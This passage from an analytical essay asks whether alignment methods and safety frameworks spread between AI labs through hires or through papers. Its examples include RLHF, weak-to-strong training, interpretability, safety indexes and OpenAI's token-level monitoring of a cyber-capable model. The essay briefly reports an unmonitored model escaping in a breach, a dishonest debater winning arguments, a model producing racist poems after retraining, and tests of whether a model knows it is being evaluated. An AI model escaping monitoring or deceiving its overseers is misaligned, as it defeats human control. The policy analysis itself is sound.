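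INPO's reviewers also had a fairly good idea of what a well-run plant looked like. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone has an equivalent idea for AI. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She thinks talk of auditing is premature until companies publish enough evidence for others to develop shared standards. Navy veterans could teach power companies how to run a reactor because they had run reactors safely for years, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence.

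For the safety floor, the most important difference between INPO and METR is that INPO had a regulator behind it. INPO repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's top managers left. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and concludes that INPO's private pressure worked partly because the commission stood behind it. A careless plant owner could ignore INPO for a while, but it still needed a licence to run a reactor. METR has no such backing, so a careless AI lab can decline to invite it.

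## Whether alignment methods travelled with people or with papers

A careless lab can adopt alignment methods without hiring anybody if they spread mainly through papers, because it can read what its rivals publish. But if the methods spread mainly through people, a lab that safety researchers avoid will learn them late or not at all.

Suppose Alder publishes a new method, and a researcher who worked on it then joins Birch. A third lab, Cedar, hires nobody who worked on it. If Birch adopts the method and Cedar doesn't, or Cedar does so years later, the researcher probably made the difference. If both adopt it within months of the paper, the paper was probably enough.

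This test can mislead. Labs often publish long after they start using a method, and sometimes they never publish. A researcher may join Birch because it already works on the method, which makes it look as though the researcher brought the method there. And Cedar may understand the paper but see no use for it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF at the big labs goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a paper that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote together. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. They wanted to train software agents on goals that people can recognise but struggle to specify, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip.

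In their method, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A rating model learns to score the clips so that its predictions fit these choices as closely as possible, and the agent trains to raise its score. If two clips score a and b, the rating model predicts that the person will choose the first with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which is about 73% for scores of 2 and 1. About an hour of human time was enough to teach behaviours such as the backflip.

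Christiano and colleagues credit researchers who had tried the basic idea on much simpler tasks in 2012 and 2014, and describe their own contribution as scaling it up to deep neural networks. So they too had learned at least part of the method from papers.

Several people who knew the method then changed labs. At OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving had worked with Christiano and Amodei on safety schemes in which people and machines talk problems through, which they needed language models to test. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), he says that he "carried that forward at DeepMind". He led a team at each lab, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. Leike moved in the opposite direction, and writes on his website that he prototyped RLHF at DeepMind and later worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT at OpenAI. Amodei and Brown left OpenAI to start Anthropic. When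 Anthropic (2021) announced its first big funding round, it listed learning from human preferences among its team's earlier research.

In 2022, all three labs published work on assistants trained with RLHF. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked alternative answers for the RLHF stage. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

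*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's version a month later. Anthropic's researchers trained it on separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and retrained it about once a week on fresh feedback. DeepMind followed in September with Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). DeepMind's researchers wrote 23 rules for Sparrow and asked testers to try to make it break one rule at a time. The testers succeeded in 8% of conversations.

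Google was also building a chatbot then, LaMDA, and Meta was building two, SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3. Glaese and colleagues point out that none of the three used reinforcement learning.

| Date of paper | System | Lab | Used RLHF | Link to the authors of the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | LaMDA | Google | No | None among its authors |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT | OpenAI | Yes | Christiano and Leike |
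| April 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | Anthropic | Yes | Amodei and Brown |
| August 2022 | BlenderBot 3 | Meta | No | None among its authors |
| September 2022 | Sparrow | DeepMind | Yes | Irving, a former colleague of Christiano and Amodei |
| July 2023 | Llama 2-Chat | Meta | Yes | None among its authors |

Up to the end of 2022, the labs in the table that used RLHF were the ones with people close to the 2017 paper, even though the paper had been public for five years. LaMDA stands out because it didn't use RLHF, although Google owned DeepMind, where half the paper's authors had worked. On timing alone, this is good evidence that people mattered in spreading the method.

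It is weaker evidence that moves between labs mattered. OpenAI and DeepMind had both known the method since 2017, so neither Irving nor Leike can have introduced it to his new employer. Ouyang and colleagues write that they followed OpenAI's own experiments of 2019 and 2020. Leike had no part in most of those because he was still at DeepMind. Irving may have brought DeepMind the narrower experience of using human feedback on language, but the Sparrow team cites OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarising text for its cycle of collecting judgements and retraining.

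Anthropic is a better example of transfer, since as a new company it could only have methods its staff brought or read about. Its paper, by Bai and colleagues, came out too soon after OpenAI's to be a copy. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate human answers, while Anthropic went almost straight to reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also note that OpenAI's rating models had at most 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Anthropic's had up to 52 billion. The founders seem to have brought a general approach from OpenAI and worked out the details again.

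A phrase from Anthropic spread more easily than the method. In 2021 Amanda Askell and her colleagues there wrote that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper adopted the wording, possibly because Askell had worked on InstructGPT before leaving OpenAI. Within a year, the Sparrow team at a third lab had borrowed it too. They apparently got it from a paper, since the team shares no author with Anthropic's 2022 paper.

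### Meta's Llama 2

Meta is the closest example of a lab adopting RLHF without a relevant hire. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023) described a chatbot trained with RLHF, partly using the same reinforcement learning algorithm as InstructGPT. None of its authors had written any of the four RLHF papers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, though someone with relevant experience might have helped without being listed as an author.

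Meta got some help from publications. Anthropic wrote in 2022 that it had released its comparison data partly to help other labs train better-aligned models, and Meta used some of that data to train its rating model for safety. But Touvron and colleagues at Meta complained that the way companies tuned closed models was "often not transparent or easily reproducible", so they had not learned everything they wanted to know from the papers.

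Meta's first large RLHF chatbot, Llama 2, appeared 16 months after the InstructGPT paper. That is a reasonable upper estimate of the head start OpenAI got from its people, because some of the delay was probably lack of interest. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Llama 2, and its success gave other companies a reason to try the method. Outsiders took longer to reproduce OpenAI's results exactly, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* did not appear until 2024.

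Meta's experience is fairly encouraging for the safety floor, since a rich lab can adopt a published alignment method when it wants to, even if it does so late and has to rediscover some details. The people who trained the earlier models may also know about failures missing from the headline figures. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that Sparrow mostly avoided racist answers to factual questions, but after his team trained it to write poetry, it would readily write horrible racist poems. A team with that experience would know to test a safe model again after teaching it something new.

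Staff moves also haven't made the labs' methods very similar. In the same interview, Irving said the labs had chosen quite different ways to train a model's character. He said OpenAI used many rules and put more weight on deferring to people, while Anthropic explained general values and added only a few hard rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have exchanged more safety researchers than any other pair of labs, so if researchers took whole methods with them, these two labs' methods should be the most alike. OpenAI's use of rules may come partly from Mia Glaese, who probably worked on Sparrow, but OpenAI could also have got the idea from the Sparrow paper.

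### Weak-to-strong generalisation

RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. They would struggle to judge a million lines of complicated code written by a model that programs better than they do. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

They first trained the weak model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it did with plenty of mistakes. Then they trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could do at best. Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

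(student − weak supervisor) / (best possible − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 70%, and the student would get 80% if trained on correct labels, it has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it. Burns and colleagues hoped for better because a strong model may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to show it what the task is.

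When a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 trained GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. Results were much worse on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model, and no technique worked in every setting. The team also warned that today's models have read a lot of human writing, so their abilities may be easier to draw out than those of a superhuman model.

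At least four of the OpenAI paper's twelve authors, Leike, Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, later worked at Anthropic. Leike and Burns co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), which removes the weak supervisor. The strong model labels the examples itself, and an algorithm searches for a set of labels that fit together. In the team's main tests, this matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowdworkers' labels. The team also used the method to produce a rating model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. Burns had published on extracting knowledge from a model without using labels before the OpenAI paper, so he seems to have pursued this interest at both labs.

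In April 2026 Leike and Kirchner returned to the original problem with Joe Benton and others. Two of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods on a test of predicting which chat answers people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude, which recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). This was a small version of the automated alignment research Leike had described to AXRP while at OpenAI. In the follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception.

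Anthropic's work here clearly resembles what the same people did at OpenAI. But nobody had to hire them to understand the method, because OpenAI had published the paper and the code. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) appeared five months later. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. It also warned against training too long on weak labels, because the student then starts to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

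Staff moves explain better than papers why a frontier lab kept funding this research after OpenAI dissolved Leike's team. A lab can learn how a method works from a paper, but someone has to persuade managers to devote computing power to it. If Google DeepMind and Meta, without hiring anyone from that team, invested as much in the method as Anthropic did, this explanation would lose most of its support.

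AI agents may soon make some tacit knowledge less valuable. If agents can do better tuning for $18,000 than two researchers managed in a week, a lab that has only the paper is at less of a disadvantage than it was in 2022. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that one of Claude's best methods brought no statistically significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production systems. Labs still seem to need people who know how to make a promising result work in a real product.

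### Scalable oversight

Weak-to-strong training is meant to produce good behaviour despite poor supervision, while scalable oversight is meant to improve the supervision. In debate, the form of scalable oversight Irving worked on at OpenAI, two models argue about an answer and a person decides which is right, in the hope that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one.

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate with human debaters. She found that a dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument if neither side could find the flaw in it. In 2026, Irving still thought nobody had a good solution to this problem. He took the research programme with him to DeepMind, where Sparrow was partly a step towards debate. Sparrow showed evidence from the web for its factual claims, and Irving told AXRP in 2022 that debates need to rest on checkable facts of this kind.

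The related idea of having models criticise each other's work has passed through several labs. Nat McAleese, the second author of the Sparrow paper, later led a project with Leike at OpenAI on models that help people find bugs in code. Leike then moved to Anthropic, where one of the four methods his colleagues tuned in 2026 was training a model to write critiques for a weaker supervisor.

These methods may have spread through papers as well as people, since papers on debate and critiques were available at every step. Anthropic also had researchers working on scalable oversight before Leike arrived, and Data Phoenix reported in 2024 that they would be expected to report to him. By August 2026, Irving guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all relying on some version of scalable oversight. All three labs had employed people who had worked on it elsewhere, and all had access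 to the papers, so their adoption of it is little evidence of whether people or papers mattered more.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers look inside a trained network for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something, such as a wheel in a picture. They also look for circuits, the connections that combine simple features into more complex ones, such as a car. In language models they have found parts called induction heads, which continue repeated text. If a document has mentioned Ada Lovelace and "Ada" appears again, an induction head uses the earlier mention to make "Lovelace" more likely to come next. Researchers can check this by switching the head off and seeing whether the model gets worse at repetition.

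Chris Olah worked on interpretability at Google, then led a team at OpenAI that published its first work on circuits in 2020, mostly about image models. He then co-founded Anthropic. Its 2021 funding announcement lists circuits among the team's previous research, and a year later Anthropic reported that it had reverse-engineered the behaviour of small language models and begun to understand how large ones match patterns. Anthropic had an interpretability programme almost at once because Olah and some of his colleagues had already built one elsewhere. This is the clearest case here of methods moving with people. Olah and his colleagues had published their ideas before they left OpenAI, but the papers alone would not have given Anthropic a working team.

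Neel Nanda's move is a less clear case. He writes on his website that he worked under Olah at Anthropic, then did independent research, and now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. But when he spoke to AXRP (2023), the interviewer said he was about to join "the language model interpretability team at DeepMind", which suggests that the team already existed. Anthropic had also published its main early papers on circuits in language models, some co-written by Nanda, about a year before. He probably improved DeepMind's research in this area but didn't introduce it.

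Nanda has also passed on know-how by means other than changing labs or publishing papers. He created TransformerLens, a free software library for studying language models, along with a long glossary and video walkthroughs of papers. According to 80,000 Hours, he had mentored about 50 people in four years. Someone who learned from him this way could bring skills that originated at Anthropic to another lab without either of them moving there from Anthropic.

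OpenAI may have adopted sparse autoencoders without hiring anyone to bring the method in. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at any time, so that people can study them one by one. Anthropic published influential results using sparse autoencoders in October 2023, and OpenAI published a large study in June 2024. Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI study, was already working there in 2023. However, Olah had previously worked at OpenAI, which may have kept some of his team's expertise.

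ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan* lists this study under a 2025 conference. By then Leike, one of its authors, had been at Anthropic for almost a year. Anyone tracing methods through publication lists by conference date and current employer would therefore credit OpenAI's work to Anthropic.

In December 2025 Nanda announced that his DeepMind team would no longer aim to reverse-engineer models completely, and would instead favour methods it could test on practical safety problems. One of his reasons was Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested. According to Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, simple steering worked better in that research than more complex methods. Steering means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction and watching how its behaviour changes. Nanda had left Anthropic by early 2023, well before it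 did this work, so he probably learned about it as any outsider could. His years with Olah may have helped him see why it mattered.

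## Whether hires explain the spread of testing and safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are easier to trace than alignment methods because companies publish them with dates. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted 13 organisations with one by October 2025. If hires had spread these documents, we would expect companies to publish them after recruiting people who had worked on a rival's. There is no public record of such a hire at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI before their first versions came out. The companies could also have copied each other's documents, responded to governments, or learned from outside evaluators who worked with several of them.

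### How a test result triggers a safeguard

Most rules in a framework have an if-then form. If tests suggest a model has reached a set threshold for a dangerous ability, the company has to apply particular safeguards. Ideally, it also promises to pause development or release if it can't apply them.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks model abilities that could lead to severe harm, including skill at cyberattacks, against two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

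On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, not only during training and tests. It also required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and much of that work stopped until staff could move it to better-protected systems.

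Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the model.

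After more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September. It released the model two days later, after adding the stronger protections against harmful cyberattacks that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. Reaching a threshold may therefore only delay a release and make it more expensive.

### Five companies' frameworks

| Company | First version | Later versions |
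|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024, May 2025, version 3 in 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025, with a rewrite under way since August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February and September 2025 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Fuller version by mid-2026 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025, updated by mid-2026 |

The five frameworks have similar outlines. Each company lists dangerous abilities, describes how it will test for them, sets some kind of threshold and names possible safeguards. All five cover models helping people make biological or chemical weapons.

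The thresholds themselves differ considerably. At Meta, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a particular threat could not occur without that model, which is a hard condition to meet when rivals have similar models. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found no procedure at xAI that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

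### Beth Barnes, METR and the first framework

Anthropic had no other company's framework to copy in September 2023. Leading companies had made voluntary promises to the White House about safety testing that July, but had not agreed to set thresholds. The main government measures on frameworks came later.

The most likely source of the testing and safety frameworks is an outside evaluator run by people who had left OpenAI. Beth Barnes moved from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano had founded after he left OpenAI. In 2022 she started a team there, ARC Evals, to test models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude so it could check whether the models could copy themselves to new computers and gather money without human help. In late 2023 the team became an independent organisation, METR.

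ARC Evals also came up with the idea of a "responsible scaling policy", Anthropic's name for its framework. When Anthropic published the first version, it credited ARC Evals with the idea and with helping with its tests of autonomous abilities.

Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, shaped safety practice at OpenAI's rival Anthropic without working there. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, but they can't have brought a framework with them, because OpenAI had none when they left.

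Researchers at different companies also worked on these ideas together. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. It proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide on training, release and security. When Anthropic published the first framework four months later, at least three labs already had staff who knew the basic idea well.

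### Government deadlines

OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic published its own, which fits Dario Amodei's account of rivals following Anthropic's lead. But OpenAI had announced in October 2023 that it was writing such a policy, and the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November. OpenAI had also worked with ARC Evals before then. It is hard to tell which of these influences mattered most. A hire from another lab is the least likely explanation, since Aleksander Madry, who led the new preparedness team, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

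Google DeepMind published its safety framework in May 2024, days before an international AI summit in Seoul. By then it could draw on two rivals' frameworks and its own research on evaluations. The summit probably influenced the date more than the content.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Williams and colleagues date the first frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and the second version of Google DeepMind's, to that month. xAI also released its draft that month. It is very unlikely that all these companies hired the right people at the same time, so the deadline is by far the best explanation for the timing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

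The deadline didn't get every company to publish a full framework. Mistral, a French company, and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, made the same promise in Seoul, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish one. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the promise.

The law now puts more pressure on companies to adopt safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

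The treatment of manipulation in these documents also suggests that governments can spread safety practices without anyone changing jobs. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped using its framework to deal with political persuasion, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models. The EU code, published that July, names four risks that companies must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, includes the EU code's four risks, which brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents.

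There is less evidence about xAI. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, runs the Center for AI Safety, an independent non-profit, so he could have brought in outside ideas without xAI hiring from a rival. But xAI released its draft framework in February 2025, right at the Seoul deadline, and had several published frameworks to imitate.

### What companies don't copy

The frameworks are public, so we can check how much companies take from each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored 12 companies' written commitments on each criterion, but did not score whether the companies kept them.

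Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. All of those commitments are public, so ignorance of what rivals have promised can't explain the gap.

The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the combined best practices would score 75% but the median was 20%. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated senior officer in charge of risk, three companies scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the other eight scored zero. Seven of the 12 also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

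Companies seem to have copied the outline of a framework and left out many of the parts that would limit their leaders. A hire might make more difference in getting those parts adopted than in writing the document, because somebody has to persuade a chief executive to give a risk officer real power. But the scores can't show whether hires do this, since most of the companies had no publicly known safety hire from a more careful lab.

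### OpenAI's framework after February 2026

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness, which is the best recent test of what one senior hire can change. OpenAI has changed a lot since then, but few of the changes can be traced to him.

In April 2025, ten months before he arrived, OpenAI announced the version of the rules that it applied to Astra (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

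In May 2026 OpenAI added its governance framework, which it presented as an explanation of how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI would probably have needed such a document no matter who ran preparedness.

The biggest changes came in August. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, isolated risky work from the internet and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and announced plans to revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) both attribute the changes to the Hugging Face breach and the test results for Astra.

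The breach happened about five months after Scandinaro started. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to a statement by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Scandinaro may have asked for wider monitoring earlier and failed to get it, or he may have misjudged the model too. Either way, it apparently took a serious incident for the company to adopt the monitoring it now requires.

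It is also unclear how much of a team he had by then. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A proposal from late September is more likely to reflect his influence. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these will eventually become safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. An experienced head of preparedness might well push for this. But other industries have used safety cases for decades, and AI researchers had already written about adapting them, so OpenAI didn't need anyone from Anthropic to suggest the idea.

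OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced outside assessors in November, a month after Anthropic did. METR was involved at both companies. Imitation or a shared evaluator explains this at least as well as a hire made nine months earlier.

The revised framework could provide better evidence. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Neither the breach nor Astra's test results forced OpenAI to give up that power, so if it did, an internal advocate would be a more plausible cause. Drafts from before and after February 2026 would be even more useful, but only OpenAI has them.

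### The lowest-rated companies

The Future of Life Institute's index has had four editions, which makes the index the best available record of whether the least careful companies are improving. For the latest edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on public documents, test results and an optional company questionnaire. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

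The scores below come from the 2024, Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
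| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The lowest score was 0.65 in the first edition, then 0.37, 0.98 and 0.33 in the next three. Some of that change comes only from adding companies. Among the six companies in the first edition, the average rose from 1.25 to 1.63 by summer 2026, but the lowest score was 0.65 both times, for Meta in 2024 and xAI in 2026.

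The lowest score among those six companies did rise for a while, reaching 1.10 in winter 2025. Then scores fell at every company the institute had already graded except Meta, with the largest falls at DeepSeek and xAI. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They gave its framework a D, just above the D- they gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had not published one.

Some of the changes may come from the index itself. The institute added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, and the membership of the panel changed slightly. Answering the questionnaire also counts towards a company's score. xAI answered it for the winter 2025 edition but not for summer 2026, while Meta did the reverse, so part of xAI's fall and Meta's rise may reflect how much they told the institute. The questionnaire can't explain DeepSeek's fall, since DeepSeek answered it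 neither time.

Hires don't explain the rise in Meta's score very well. Summer Yue joined in July 2025, but the score had hardly changed by the winter edition, which used evidence up to November. The founders of Virtue AI probably joined too late to affect the summer 2026 score, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Yue's work could have taken more than a few months to affect the score, but new legal requirements and the questionnaire are also plausible causes.

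OpenAI gained more points between the first edition and the latest than any other company, even though it had lost many safety researchers in 2024. Most of them left before the first edition came out, so the scores can't show what OpenAI lost when they left. But the company evidently improved its published practices afterwards without them.

The SaferAI study covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether the lowest scores have changed. Its lowest scorer, Cohere, isn't usually counted as a frontier lab. xAI is more worrying because it builds frontier models. It has a published framework, one of the lowest scores in the index, and hardly any safety researchers publicly known to have come from the leading labs.

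### Clauses about less careful rivals

Companies can also spread lower standards through their frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations took competitors' models into account, or seemed to, when judging the risk of their own. This could let a company weaken its safeguards because a rival with a similar model has weaker ones.

Anthropic's first framework allowed something like this only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also push for US regulation.

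Google DeepMind followed in February 2025 by making its commitments partly dependent on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in April. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. Three leading labs had made their safeguards more dependent on rivals within about six months, and no known hire explains the change.

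Anthropic and OpenAI argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help from another. OpenAI promises to relax its safeguards for this reason only if doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to make any such change public and to stay more protective than the other model's developer.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge this. A company would need to know how capable its rival's model is and how good the rival's safeguards are, and rivals often keep this information secret. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the relevant threshold.

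Total risk can also rise when a careful company copies a careless one, because some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose Cedar has 10 million users and causes one serious accident per million users, while Alder has 100 million users and causes 0.1 per million. Each causes 10 accidents. If Alder lowers its safeguards to Cedar's level, it causes 100 accidents, and the total rises from 20 to 110.

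A lab can keep a promise to stay slightly better than its worst competitor and still become much less safe. In the earlier scoring example, Alder, Birch and Cedar had safety scores of 8, 5 and 2. If Alder and Birch both dropped to one point above Cedar, the average would fall from 5 to 2.7 while the lowest score stayed at 2. The lowest score is therefore not enough to judge an industry by, especially if the careful labs have most of the users or the most powerful models.

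Companies can reverse these changes. Google DeepMind removed its broad clause in September 2025, although it may still relax security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached certain danger levels. Some gave competitors' behaviour as a reason.

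People who join from a rival lab may know better than anyone else at their new employer how good the rival's safeguards are. That knowledge could correct a mistaken belief that would have led the company to weaken its own safeguards, or it could give the company a reason to weaken them. But their duty to protect the rival's secrets may prevent them from sharing it.

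## Whether newcomers change an organisation's culture or adopt it

A careful researcher who joins a careless lab may make its staff more careful, or may gradually become as careless as they are. Nobody has measured which is more common at AI labs. The evidence is better for doctors and financial advisers, because economists can follow detailed records of their work from one employer to the next.

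### Cardiologists who moved

American cardiologists often treat similar patients differently depending on where they work. Catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the patient's heart to look for blocked arteries, is far more common after heart attacks in some regions than in others. Doctors in the regions where it is more common may prefer the procedure, or something about the region may push any doctor towards it.

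Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, separated these explanations by comparing cardiologists who started in the same region and later moved to different ones. They had practised similarly before moving, but afterwards a doctor's behaviour changed by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for every point of difference between the two regions. For example, a cardiologist who moved from a region where 40% of patients had the procedure to one where 50% did would go from using it on about 40% of patients to between 46% and 48%. The whole change came in the first year. According to Healthcare Economist's (2022) summary, the hospital mattered significantly more than the wider region.

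In the earlier example, Alder's safety practice scored 8 and Cedar's scored 2. If safety researchers adapt as much as cardiologists do, the score of someone who moved from Alder to Cedar would fall to between 3.2 and 4.4 within a year. That is most of the way to Cedar's score, but the newcomer would still be more careful than their colleagues.

The comparison has an important gap, because Molitor measured how much doctors changed after moving, but not how much they changed the hospitals they joined. More catheterisation isn't always better care, so the study also can't show whether doctors who move are more likely to keep good habits than bad ones.

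It is also unclear whether the cardiologists changed their minds. Molitor counts a hospital's capacity as part of the environment, and a doctor can't do a procedure the hospital has no room for. Beheshti and Neller, who study prescribing, point out that doctors hold very different beliefs about the best treatment for similar patients. David Cutler and colleagues compared regional spending with doctors' answers about imaginary patients, and concluded that these beliefs explain much of the regional differences in spending. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Molitor's result.

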